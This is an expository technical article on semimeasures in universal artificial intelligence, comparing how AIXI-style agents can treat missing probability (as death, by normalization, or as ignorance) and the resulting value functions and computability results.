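# How normalization choices in an agent's predictive model change its behavior

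## Probabilities that fall short of one, and why agents have them

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Its predictive model gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next, given the past and the action it is considering. Its valuation rule then turns those predictions into one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number.

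In textbook cases, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to one, and the valuation rule is a plain weighted average. In many agents, they add up to less than one. This can happen when a program inside the model halts, a simulation runs out of time, a situation resembles nothing in the training data, or a language model puts some of its probability on text that the surrounding software cannot execute. The agent still has to choose an action, so its design includes some convention for handling the missing probability, even if the designer never considered it. Two agents with identical predictions but different conventions can differ in how much risk they take, how they treat their own shutdown, and how they explore.

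### How an agent values the future

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a cycle in which, at each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the actions are motor movements and network packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the record of all past actions and percepts, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action.

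In this theory, an environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next percept. A predictive model is therefore the same kind of mathematical object as the environment it describes.

Rewards arriving forever can add up to infinity, so the theory discounts them by weighting each time step, with weights that have a finite sum. The most common scheme is geometric, with weight γ^t at step t for some γ below one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, which is the sum of all possible rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight and its probability. Any shortfall in the probabilities affects the value through this last factor.

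### Semimeasures and their loss

The mathematical name for probabilities that may fall short is a semimeasure. A semimeasure ν gives every finite sequence x a number ν(x), the probability that events begin with x. The empty sequence gets at most one, and the one-step continuations of x together get at most ν(x). The difference is the semimeasure loss at x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. If the loss is zero everywhere and the empty sequence gets exactly one, ν is an ordinary probability measure.

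Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple defective case over sequences of zeros and ones. The empty sequence gets probability 1, and every other sequence of length n gets 2^−(n+1). "0" and "1" therefore get 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost before the first symbol. No more is lost after that. For example, "00" and "01" get 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 that "0" had. The remaining half is distributed as it would be for fair coin flips. This model could describe either a process that fails to start half the time or a forecaster that assigns only half its probability.

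An agent choosing an action needs to know the loss given its history and that action. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define this one-step loss as one minus the sum of the conditional probabilities of all next percepts, given the history and the action. If a history has probability 0.2 and its continuations under some action total 0.15, the loss in the first sense is 0.05, but the one-step loss is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Different actions can have different gaps, so an agent, unlike a passive forecaster, can steer toward missing probability or away from it. Small gaps also compound. A model that loses a tenth of its remaining probability at every step has about 12 percent left after twenty steps.

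### AIXI and the universal mixture

Much of the theory concerns an agent that nobody can build. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that starts out ignorant of its environment and considers every environment that a program can generate. Its predictive model is a weighted average of all of them, the universal mixture:

ξ = Σ w_ν ν, with w_ν = 2^−K(ν)

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, so each extra bit halves an environment's starting weight. As percepts arrive, weight moves to the environments that gave them high probability. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture. The construction extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting sequences.

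*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, the expected reward across all computable environments with simpler ones weighted more. The paper notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. AIXI still guides work on real systems. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) treat AIXI as an idealization of large neural networks' preference for simple explanations.

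An ideal agent's probabilities add up to less than one because of a limit on what can be computed. The agent's universal mixture averages over a list of candidate programs, some of which produce output forever while others stop partway. As Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. Running a program for longer doesn't settle this, since a program that has written nothing for a million steps may write its next symbol one step later. The list therefore has to include all of them, and the ones that stop bring the mixture's total probability below one.

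*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a "measure mixture" that leaves out the contribution of every program whose output is finite. Its total probability falls short of one only at the very start, and multiplying by a single constant corrects this. But no algorithm can separate the programs with finite output from the rest.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence of bits. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence it never learns by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives probability one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is.

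The solution follows an approach from the theory of computable functions. No computable list can contain exactly the computable functions that always return a value, because any such list can be used to construct another such function that differs from every entry. This construction fails if the list may also include functions that are undefined on some inputs, because an entry may have no value at the input where the new function is supposed to differ from it. Allowing semimeasures enlarges the class of probability measures in the same way. The universal mixture belongs to this larger class, and its probabilities are at least a constant fraction of those assigned by any other member, where the constant depends on the member.

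Besides missing some probability, the universal mixture is computable only in a weaker sense. It is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate its values from below with estimates that only rise and that converge on the true value, but nobody can tell how far an estimate still has to go. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's predictions of the next symbol are only limit computable. A program's successive estimates of a prediction converge on it but may go up or down along the way, because each is a ratio of two rising numbers.

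In this account, semimeasures were introduced to make a universal predictor possible, and Sterkenburg calls them "primarily a formal necessity". Any interpretation of the gap as something an agent should care about came later and needs a separate argument.

### Four places where probability goes missing

The theory of AIXI deals with the shortfall that comes from programs halting or looping. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that reads random coin flips and writes symbols on a tape it cannot erase. The probabilities of its outputs add up to one only if, with probability one, the machine keeps writing forever. It can stop writing by halting or by getting stuck in an endless loop, and the tape looks the same in both cases.

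Planners that imagine the future step by step lose probability when they hit a time or compute limit. Each imagined sequence of steps is called a rollout, a word that also covers steps taken in the real environment. Leike proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after a horizon changes the value by at most the share of discount weight beyond it. For a horizon of fifty steps, that share is about half a percent when γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent when γ = 0.99. Suppose a planner runs a hundred equally likely rollouts and its budget expires with thirty of them unfinished. The completed rollouts carry 0.7 of the probability, and the planner needs some way to account for the remaining 0.3.

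Unfamiliar situations produce a subtler gap. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers a model whose training penalizes it for giving low probability to what actually happened. Even perfect training determines the model's predictions only in situations that the training data reached, and elsewhere they can be anything. A neural network's probabilities will usually still add up to one there, which hides the gap. It becomes visible only in models whose probabilities can add up to less than one, such as those Ebtekar and Cohen use. In their account, the future under the universal mixture becomes ambiguous at novel moments, meaning moments that a short program can distinguish from everything before them. Their proofs group together two bad outcomes at a future step: a negative reward, and no reward at all because the model has stopped emitting percepts.

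Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the probabilities of the next token add up to one, but the probabilities of complete, usable responses can add up to less. Suwandi points out that properly normalized token probabilities do not guarantee that a response ever ends, and so assumes a maximum length and a rule that forces completion by then. A response can also end but be unusable. Suppose a language model plays chess through a program that accepts only legal moves, and it gives legal moves a total probability of 0.8 and illegal moves, commentary and garbled notation the other 0.2. This shortfall is in the agent's choice of action, not in its prediction of the next observation, but the same question arises of whether to scale the 0.8 up to one or treat the failed 0.2 as an event with its own consequences.

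A model's probabilities can sum to less than one even if the true environment never ends. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment always returns another percept, although the models in their agent's mixture may stop. Wyeth and Hutter also allow true environments that can end.

### The same predictions, a different choice

In a one-step example, an agent chooses between actions A and B. For A, its model assigns probability 0.5 to a reward of 2 and leaves the remaining 0.5 unassigned. For B, the model assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1.2.

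B has no gap, so it is worth 1.2 however the agent treats gaps. If the agent counts A's gap as zero reward, A is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the agent takes B. If it instead divides A's probabilities by their sum, the reward of 2 gets probability 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so A is worth 2 and the agent takes A. The agent's predictions and the rewards are the same in both cases.

Each convention in effect assigns a reward to the gap. If the missing half of A has reward d, then A is worth 1 + 0.5d, and it beats B once d exceeds 0.4. Counting the gap as zero sets d to 0. Scaling up is equivalent to setting d to 2, which assumes that the missing half would have had the same reward as the predicted half. A cautious agent might set d to the lowest reward it considers possible. If that is 0, the result is the same as counting the gap as zero; if it is −3, A is worth −0.5. More generally, for an action with reward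 r and total probability p, scaling up and counting as zero disagree whenever the certain alternative's reward lies between p × r and r, a range that widens as the gap grows.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe two ways a designer could handle undefined rewards in their agent. The designer can condition on the reward being defined, which amounts to normalizing, or give undefined rewards a default value, such as 0 or the worst value in the range. They choose 0 for simplicity and expect their results to hold under the other options too. Their agent is cautious mainly because its model allows for a large negative reward that the true environment never gives. The convention decides the case above only because nothing else in that example distinguishes a gap from a reward.

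There are three competing interpretations of the missing probability. Martin and colleagues treat it as the chance that the agent's experience ends, which affects total reward in the same way as entering a permanent state with zero reward. It can also be seen as a defect of the predictor and shared out among the remaining predictions, as in Solomonoff's normalization, which divides them by their sum at every step. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it can stand for ignorance. The model then describes a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and a pessimistic agent values each action by the worst distribution in that set.

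## First view: the missing probability is the chance that experience ends

Martin and colleagues start with the case where an agent acts and receives no percept. A policy accepts only histories that end in a percept, so it now has no input and the agent never acts again. They call this death and define the probability of dying at a step as the one-step loss at that step.

This view reads the model's probabilities literally. If the probabilities of all possible next percepts sum to 0.97, then under the model there is a 3 percent chance that no percept arrives. Anyone who prefers another reading has to explain why the probabilities shouldn't be taken literally.

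The definition can also express any pattern of risk. If we start with an environment that loses no probability, choose a death risk d for each history and action, and multiply the next-percept probabilities there by 1 − d, we get a semimeasure whose one-step loss is exactly d. The risk can be zero for a hundred steps and then jump to one half, or it can apply only to a single action, such as stepping off a cliff. Infinitely many semimeasures fit the same pattern of risk, because the pattern determines only the total probability of the next percepts, not the probability of each one.

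A theorem by Wyeth and Hutter shows that this interpretation is consistent, though it does not prove that a gap must mean an ending. They extend the space of outcomes to include finite histories that have stopped as well as infinite ones. Every semimeasure that starts at one then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the larger space. Under that measure, the probability that a history stops at x equals the semimeasure loss at x. In their example from the previous section, where half the probability disappears before the first symbol, that half becomes the probability of the empty history.

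### An explicit death state gives the same values

A more familiar way to model death is a death state, an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept and reward forever. Nothing stops an environment from having a death state and losing probability as well, which would seem to give the agent two ways to die. Martin and colleagues' Theorem 5 removes the duplication by turning the loss into a death state. Given an environment μ, they build a matching environment μ′ as follows:

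1. Add a death percept that does not occur in μ.
2. Leave the probabilities of all ordinary percepts as they were.
3. Give the death percept the whole one-step loss as its probability.
4. Once the death percept has occurred, repeat it with probability one, whatever the agent does.
5. Set its reward to 0.

If the ordinary percepts had a total probability of 0.97, the death percept gets 0.03. The probabilities in μ′ therefore add up to one at every step.

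The proof compares the value of one policy in the two environments. That value is a sum over all steps and all percept sequences leading up to them, and each term is a discount weight times a reward times a probability. In μ′, some sequences contain no death percept. They have the same rewards and probabilities as in μ, so they contribute the same amount. In every other sequence the latest percept is the death percept, because death repeats forever. Its reward is 0, so the term is 0. What remains is the sum for μ. Every policy keeps its value, and the best policy in one environment is the best in the other. (The policy needs some rule for acting after death, but any rule will do, since those actions have no effect.)

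At each step in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2 with a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weight at step t is 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of still receiving rewards halves at every step. The matching environment assigns that one-half chance to a death percept worth 0 instead, and the totals are again 1 and 2/3.

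An agent that maximizes this sum therefore treats death as worth exactly zero from then on, because the sum has no term for a percept that never came. The model contains neither a death percept nor a reward attached to one, so this value is, as Martin and colleagues put it, "nowhere explicitly represented". No outcome can be worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none can be better if all rewards are negative.

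A steady risk of death works like extra discounting. If the agent loses a fraction d of the remaining probability at every step, the chance of receiving the reward at step t is multiplied by (1 − d)^t, so a geometric discount factor of γ acts like a factor of γ(1 − d). With γ = 0.99 and a risk of 1 percent per step, a reward of 1 at every step, starting at step 1, is worth about 49 instead of 99.

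Martin and colleagues see the agreement between the two definitions as a reason for confidence that the definitions capture something general about death. But this agreement comes partly from their choice of death reward. A death state with a reward of −1 is an equally legitimate model, and the definitions are not equivalent under it. The theorem establishes how missing probability affects an agent that maximizes this sum, but not whether the gaps in AIXI's model occur in situations where its hardware is in danger.

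### Two ways to count the rewards of a life that ends

Theorem 5 also depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI used a different sum for the infinite-horizon agent, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that the two come apart when probability is missing. For an agent that follows a fixed policy from the start, let ν(h) be the probability of a history h, and let r_k and γ_k be the reward and discount weight at step k. Leaving out a constant that only rescales the values, the recursive value function is

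V = Σ_k Σ_h γ_k r_k ν(h), with h running over histories of length k

and the iterative value function is

W = lim_{m→∞} Σ_h ν(h) (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m), with h running over histories of length m.

In V, each reward is multiplied by the probability of the history up to that reward, so what happens later doesn't change how much it counts. In W, all the rewards up to step m are multiplied by the probability of the whole history up to step m, and m then goes to infinity. A history that stops at step 50 has no continuation of length 51, so once m exceeds 50, all its rewards drop out of the sum, including those the agent has already received.

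The recursive function takes its name from a step-by-step identity. The value of an action is the sum, over possible next percepts, of each percept's probability times the reward it brings plus the value of continuing from there. If no percept comes, there is no term to add. (The letters V and W trade places between the 2015 paper and later ones. The usage here follows Leike's thesis.)

Leike and Hutter's Proposition 19 shows how far apart the two functions can be. An agent makes one choice:

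- Action α pays a reward of 1, and then the environment ends.
- Action β pays a small reward ε, and then the environment continues forever with rewards of 0.

For α, the only history with positive probability has length one. The recursive sum counts its reward and gives γ_1. In the iterative sum, every history of length two or more has probability zero, so the total is 0 for every m above one and the limit is 0. For β, both functions give γ_1 ε, because its history never ends. The recursive agent therefore takes α, and the iterative agent takes β. The proposition holds for every positive ε, so the iterative agent would give up a reward of 1 for a reward of one millionth in a history that continues, even though it would receive no further reward.

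Leike and Hutter say the iterative function "conditions on surviving forever", meaning that it counts only the rewards in timelines that never end. Conditioning in probability theory would also divide by the probability of survival, which the iterative function does not do. For α that probability is zero, so the conditional expectation would be undefined, while the iterative value is 0.

The missing division also matters when survival is possible. Suppose a third action, δ, pays 1 at once, after which the environment ends with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues forever with rewards of 0. With ε = 0.2 and values in units of the first discount weight, the three rules compare as follows:

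| Action | Recursive value | Iterative value | Value conditional on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| α: reward 1, then certain end | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| β: reward 0.2, no end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| δ: reward 1, then 0.9 chance of ending | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that truly conditioned on survival would ignore the danger in δ and prefer δ to β. The iterative agent prefers β because it multiplies δ's reward by the 0.1 chance of survival and never divides by that chance. The phrase can therefore mislead, because true conditioning makes an agent indifferent to the risk of death, while the iterative function makes it more averse to that risk than the recursive function does.

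The gap between the two values equals the sum, over all histories that end, of the probability of that ending times the discounted rewards received before it. In the perilous environment, suppose the agent takes action 1 once, then action 2 once, then action 1 forever. The recursive value is 7/8 and the iterative value is 5/8. The difference of 1/4 is the 1/2 chance of dying at the second step times the discounted reward of 1/2 received at the first.

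Theorem 5 therefore fails for the iterative function. The matching environment μ′ loses no probability, so its histories are infinite and both functions agree on them. In μ′, α is worth γ_1 under either function. If its designer added an explicit death state with reward 0, an iterative agent that takes β in the original environment would switch to α, while the recursive agent's behavior would not change.

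The iterative formula was natural to write down. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, trace it to minimax search, in which game programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and evaluate the result. Extending the number of moves to infinity works as long as every history continues. Leike and Hutter call the recursive function "arguably the correct one" and rewrite their earlier results in terms of it. The informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* gives the plainest reason for preferring it, which is that an agent should get credit for the rewards it earns before the sequence ends.

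### How hard each value is to approximate

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive function mainly because of computability, and they decline to argue about whether an environment can really end. AIXI is not computable, but they hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce successive answers that converge on the right one. They think an ideal agent without this property could not guide practical research.

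With either function, when two actions have exactly equal value, successive approximations can never confirm the tie. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring only a near-optimal policy, whose value is always within some fixed ε of the best. Recursive AIXI with discounting is then limit computable.

In the proof, the value of an action is a fraction. The numerator is the best achievable sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the history leading to it. The denominator is the probability of the history so far times the remaining discount weight. A program can approximate both from below, because the universal mixture is lower semicomputable and looking one step further ahead can only add to the numerator. The ratio of these approximations converges, as it does for the mixture's predictions, so the program can estimate the value of each action and choose the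 one with the highest current estimate. It eventually settles on a near-best action.

The numerator rises because rewards are nonnegative. If the next reward were negative, looking further ahead could lower the total, and the argument would fail. In an environment that loses no probability, a designer can satisfy this assumption by adding a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. When probability is missing, adding a constant changes how every reward compares with death, whose value stays fixed at zero. Wyeth and Hutter likewise find that the standard value function is not lower semicomputable in general when rewards can be negative.

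The iterative sum can fall even when all rewards are positive. Each time the program looks further ahead, it may find that more histories end, which removes their earlier rewards from the total. The estimates can therefore stay high for a long time even if the final value is zero.

Leike and Hutter use this to prove a hardness result. They construct an environment that behaves like the universal mixture until it sends a signal encoding a number n. After the signal, action α gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 per step as long as a series of checks succeeds, and the environment ends at the first failure. For example, the checks could run program number n on input 1, then on input 2, and so on, and the agent would receive a reward each time a run finishes. If some run never finishes, the next percept never comes.

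The iterative value of β is then high if program n halts on every input and zero if it fails to halt on even one. Leike and Hutter mix this environment with the ordinary universal mixture, at weights of 1/2 and 1/8, which gives another valid universal mixture. In that mixture, the value of the right action is at least 1/8 higher than that of any other. Any policy within 1/9 of the best must therefore choose the right action, and its choice reveals whether program n halts on every input. No limit computable procedure can determine this for all programs.

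A recursive agent facing the same choice has an easier task. Suppose the program first fails on input 1,000 and γ is 0.99. The 999 rewards before the failure carry more than 99.99 percent of the discount weight, so β is plainly better and the agent does not need to know what happens afterwards. Discounting does not help the iterative agent, because an ending at any distance cancels everything before it.

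Leike and Hutter show that near-optimal iterative AIXI is harder than limit computable for some choices of the universal machine behind AIXI's prior, but they do not show this for every choice. For some universal machines, even a near-optimal recursive agent has to solve the ordinary halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, near-optimal versions of both agents are limit computable, because the sum then runs to a fixed step. If the agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable and loses no probability, the iterative and recursive values are equal and a near-optimal policy is fully computable.

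### Other values for a finished history

The two functions differ only in the value they assign to a history that has ended. The recursive function assigns it the discounted rewards received so far, and the iterative function assigns it zero. Once finished histories have their own probabilities, a designer can assign them other values too. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that maximizes the expected value of a utility function over both finite and infinite histories. The utility could depend on the agent's observations rather than its rewards, and it could make an early ending better or worse than the rewards received up to that point.

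They impose one condition, continuity, which means that a long enough initial part of a history almost determines its utility. Without a condition like this, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, by taking a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes that action at step t. With no discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

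Continuity limits the rewards and penalties a designer can assign to death. A penalty that shrinks with the discount weights is allowed, and so is a death state with any constant reward, because a death in the far future then changes the total very little. A penalty of the same size at every date violates continuity, because even an arbitrarily late death subtracts the full amount. The iterative function also violates continuity whenever rewards are positive. It gives zero to a history that stops after a million steps, but counts all the rewards of a history that matches it for those steps and continues forever. Iterative AIXI still has optimal policies, but proving this requires a separate theorem.

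The expected value can be harder to approximate even when the utility is continuous and computable. The probability that a history ends at a given point is the probability of reaching that point minus the total probability of continuing past it, and a program can approximate both only from below. As the program runs, its estimate of the second may rise more than its estimate of the first, so an apparent chance of death can shrink or vanish. The recursive function with nonnegative rewards avoids this problem because it multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it and doesn't use the probability of an ending.

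## Second view: the missing probability should be shared among the remaining predictions

A program in a predictive model can stop without anything stopping in the world. If a weather service normally averages ten forecasting programs and two of them crash, it averages the other eight instead of reporting a 20 percent chance of no weather tomorrow. The second view treats the missing probability in AIXI's model the same way.

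Wyeth and Hutter point out that the first view assumes each program in the universal mixture is a process that may be generating the agent's experience. But one can also treat the mixture as a practical way to combine predictions, without assuming that any of the programs is true. Then a program that stops has only failed to predict, and the mixture could predict better if that program's share of the probability went to the programs that still make predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

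Sterkenburg raises a related difficulty for the first view. Solomonoff's framework is supposed to be general because any prediction problem can be written as a sequence of bits. If the world might end, the bits could encode that too, so the missing probability wouldn't be needed to represent it.

### Dividing by the sum at every step

Solomonoff's normalization turns a semimeasure ν into an ordinary probability measure. It gives the empty sequence probability 1, and then sets

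ν_norm(xa) = ν_norm(x) × ν(xa) / Σ_b ν(xb)

where the sum runs over every symbol b that could follow x. Suppose a model gives the next bit a 0.6 chance of being 0 and a 0.2 chance of being 1. The sum is 0.8, so the normalized probabilities are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds are still three to one. The corrections multiply along a sequence: if the model loses a fifth of its probability at every step, ten steps of normalization make each sequence about nine times as probable as before. An agent applies the formula separately to each history and action, which removes any reason to avoid an action because its gap is large.

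Leike proves that normalization never lowers the probability of a sequence. Each new symbol multiplies the original probability by ν(xa)/ν(x) and the normalized one by ν(xa)/Σ_b ν(xb). The sum can't exceed ν(x), so the normalized factor is at least as large. The normalized mixture therefore still gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that any computable source gives it. The main theorems about the universal mixture require only this property.

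Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, argues that normalizing also makes the predictor more accurate. If a computable random source generates the bits, the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over the whole sequence is at most −½ ln c, where c is the constant fraction just mentioned. This bound is finite however long the sequence gets, so the errors have to shrink. Normalization can raise c, which lowers the bound. Solomonoff calls the improvement large but gives no figure. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is roughly 350, and an eightfold increase in c would lower it by only about 1.

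Solomonoff also writes that this formula gives the largest possible ratio of normalized to original probability for every string, which can't be literally true. In the example above, giving the whole missing 0.2 to the bit 1 would double its probability, while the formula raises it by only a quarter. For a single next bit, the formula does make the smaller of the two proportional increases as large as possible. For longer strings, it may not maximize the smallest increase. If all the loss comes after a first bit of 0, stepwise normalization leaves the probabilities of strings that begin with 1 unchanged, while multiplying the probabilities of all strings of length two by one constant would raise every one of them.

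### Other ways to close the gap

That last alternative, carried out over ever longer strings, leads to the measure mixture:

ξ̄(x) = lim_{n→∞} Σ_y ξ(xy), with y running over strings of length n

A program that prints fifty symbols and stops contributes nothing to strings of length fifty-one, so it drops out of the limit that defines the measure mixture. When the measure mixture is rescaled to sum to one, it equals the universal mixture conditional on the output never ending. Stepwise normalization uses a much weaker condition, assuming at each step only that one more symbol arrives.

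A third method normalizes each program's predictions before taking their weighted average. If a program assigns probability 0.3 to the next bit being 0 and 0.1 to it being 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. A program that has stopped altogether has no probabilities to scale up, so its weight has to go to the other programs.

Two hypotheses are enough to make the methods disagree. Hypothesis A prints zeros forever. Before each symbol, hypothesis B stops with probability one half and otherwise prints a 1. With equal weights on the two, the predictions for the first symbol are:

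| Treatment | First symbol is 0 | First symbol is 1 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stepwise normalization | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Normalizing each hypothesis first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditioning on endless output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is still running after n steps with probability 2^−n, so the probability that it prints forever is zero. Conditioning on endless output therefore removes B before the first symbol. Stepwise normalization removes only the half of B's weight assigned to stopping immediately. Normalizing each hypothesis first leaves B's weight unchanged, because the only symbol B predicts is 1.

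The treatments also update the weights of hypotheses differently. Suppose two programs predict the same symbols, but one has a one-half probability of stopping at each step. After ten symbols, stepwise normalization cuts that program's weight relative to the other's by a factor of about a thousand. Normalizing each hypothesis first leaves their relative weights unchanged. If stopping is just a defect, it isn't obvious that a program should lose credibility for a stop that didn't happen, so the second view by itself doesn't settle which treatment to use.

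Conditioning on endless output causes a special problem for agents. Leike and Hutter require environments to be chronological, meaning that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Suppose a hypothesis stops only if the agent presses a certain button at step ten. An agent that planned to press it and conditioned on endless output would have to rule the hypothesis out at step one, and its prediction of the next percept would change with its plans. Stepwise normalization avoids this, since it looks only one percept ahead. (Software that masks a language model's invalid tokens one at a time also conditions stepwise.)

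Another way to assign the missing probability is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. One can ask it whether a program's next bit is 0 with probability greater than p. If the program prints 0 with probability 0.6, prints 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.6 and no for every p above 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the program's behavior doesn't determine the answer. The completed probability of a 0 is the value of p at which the oracle's answers change from yes to no, which can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Solomonoff's normalization gives 0.75, one of many permitted completions, and the full set of them is the credal set of the third view. Conditioning on endless output can give a result outside that set, as it does in the table, where it lowers the probability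 of a 1 from 1/4 to 0.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that have to predict one another. If one agent simulates a second, which simulates the first, the calculation may never return an answer. Probability then goes missing because the calculation doesn't finish, not because an agent might die. The oracle gives both agents consistent probabilities, so each agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself.

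### A pattern that only the normalized predictor learns with certainty

The strongest evidence for normalizing comes from sequences that no computable process generates. For sequences that a computable process does generate, normalizing makes little difference. Solomonoff's predictor provably converges to the true probabilities of any computable source with or without normalization, and nearly all other results in the field also hold either way, which is a fair reason to think the choice unimportant.

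*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) describes an exception, a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The even bits are easy to predict, but the usual theorems don't cover them, because the odd bits may follow no computable rule, and then the sequence as a whole has no computable source. Learning to label a series of images has the same structure. The label follows a fairly simple rule given the image, but there may be no simple rule for which image comes next.

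Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor's probability for the correct even bit converges to 1 on every such sequence. The argument compares programs that get an even bit wrong with programs that get it right:

1. Take the programs whose output agrees with the sequence up to some even position and then has the wrong bit there.
2. Cut off each program's output just after its first wrong bit. The copying rule is computable, so a machine can check for the error while the program runs. Each program now prints one finite string and halts.
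3. The programs that print a given string and halt have about the same total probability if we flip the string's last bit, because a short piece of extra code does the flipping. "About the same" means within a constant factor.
4. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, programs that print exactly the sequence so far and then halt make up a vanishing share of all programs whose output begins that way.

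The wrong bit's probability therefore becomes negligible compared to the right bit's. After normalization the two probabilities add up to 1, so the right bit's probability goes to 1.

The unnormalized probability of the wrong bit vanishes as well, but the rest of the probability can go missing instead of going to the right bit. Lattimore and colleagues show that this happens by constructing a sequence. They pick a number n, start from the empty string and approximate the universal mixture from below. Whenever the estimate for one of the two possible continuations exceeds 2^−n, they append the other bit. Each step rules out a continuation with probability greater than 2^−n, so the process must end, at a string z whose two continuations together have probability at most 2 × 2^−n. But z is much more probable, because n is enough to specify it, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to write down.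 For n = 20, ignoring constant factors, z has a probability of about 1 in 400 and its continuations together about 1 in 500,000, so almost all of z's probability is missing.

Lattimore and colleagues then join such strings for larger and larger n and write every bit twice. Any program that prints the original string and stops has a counterpart, longer by a fixed number of bits, that stops just before a copied bit. The gap at the even positions therefore keeps returning to at least some fixed size, so the probability of the correct bit doesn't converge to 1.

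Someone who only has to guess the next bit can ignore all this. On the constructed sequence, the unnormalized probability of the right bit stays above a positive constant while that of the wrong bit goes to zero, so from some point on the more probable bit is always the right one. An agent that compares rewards can't ignore it. If the right bit has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.001, a bet that pays 1 on the right bit is worth 0.3 with the gap counted as zero reward and about 0.997 after normalization. (The theorems themselves concern passive prediction, in which no action affects the sequence.)

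The result covers any computable rule that either predicts the next bit or explicitly abstains, as long as its predictions are always correct and it makes infinitely many of them. A slightly stronger version only requires the rule to return an answer on every initial segment of the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails for rules that run forever instead of abstaining, such as a rule that predicts the ones, but not the zeros, in a list of which programs halt. They also leave open whether the normalized predictor learns patterns with some randomness, and they prove no rate of convergence, so an agent might wait a very long time for the benefit.

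### What each version costs in computability

Leike and Hutter classify the versions by how closely a program can approximate them. In this table, a halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program eventually stops.

| Version | Probability of a sequence | Probability of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
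| Stepwise-normalized mixture | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture | Approximable from above with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |
| Measure mixture, scaled to one | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

Neither form of the measure mixture is limit computable without the oracle, at least for some choices of universal machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves this with an argument similar to the hardness proof for the iterative value function. The proof uses programs that print a label and then a zero each time a search succeeds. The measure mixture gives a program's label extra probability exactly when all of the program's infinitely many searches succeed. No limit computable procedure can determine whether this happens for every program.

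The same paper uses the copied bits to show that even the unnormalized mixture's next-symbol probabilities are not lower semicomputable. If they were, they could be used to define a lower semicomputable semimeasure that treats every copied bit as certain and takes its probabilities for the odd bits from the mixture. The mixture would have to give each sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability this semimeasure gives it. Its probabilities for the copied bits would then have to converge to 1, but they don't on the sequence built by Lattimore and colleagues.

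Stepwise normalization thus makes the probabilities of whole sequences harder to compute. But a predictor needs the probability of the next symbol, which is limit computable with or without normalization, so Lattimore and colleagues conclude that normalization doesn't make prediction harder.

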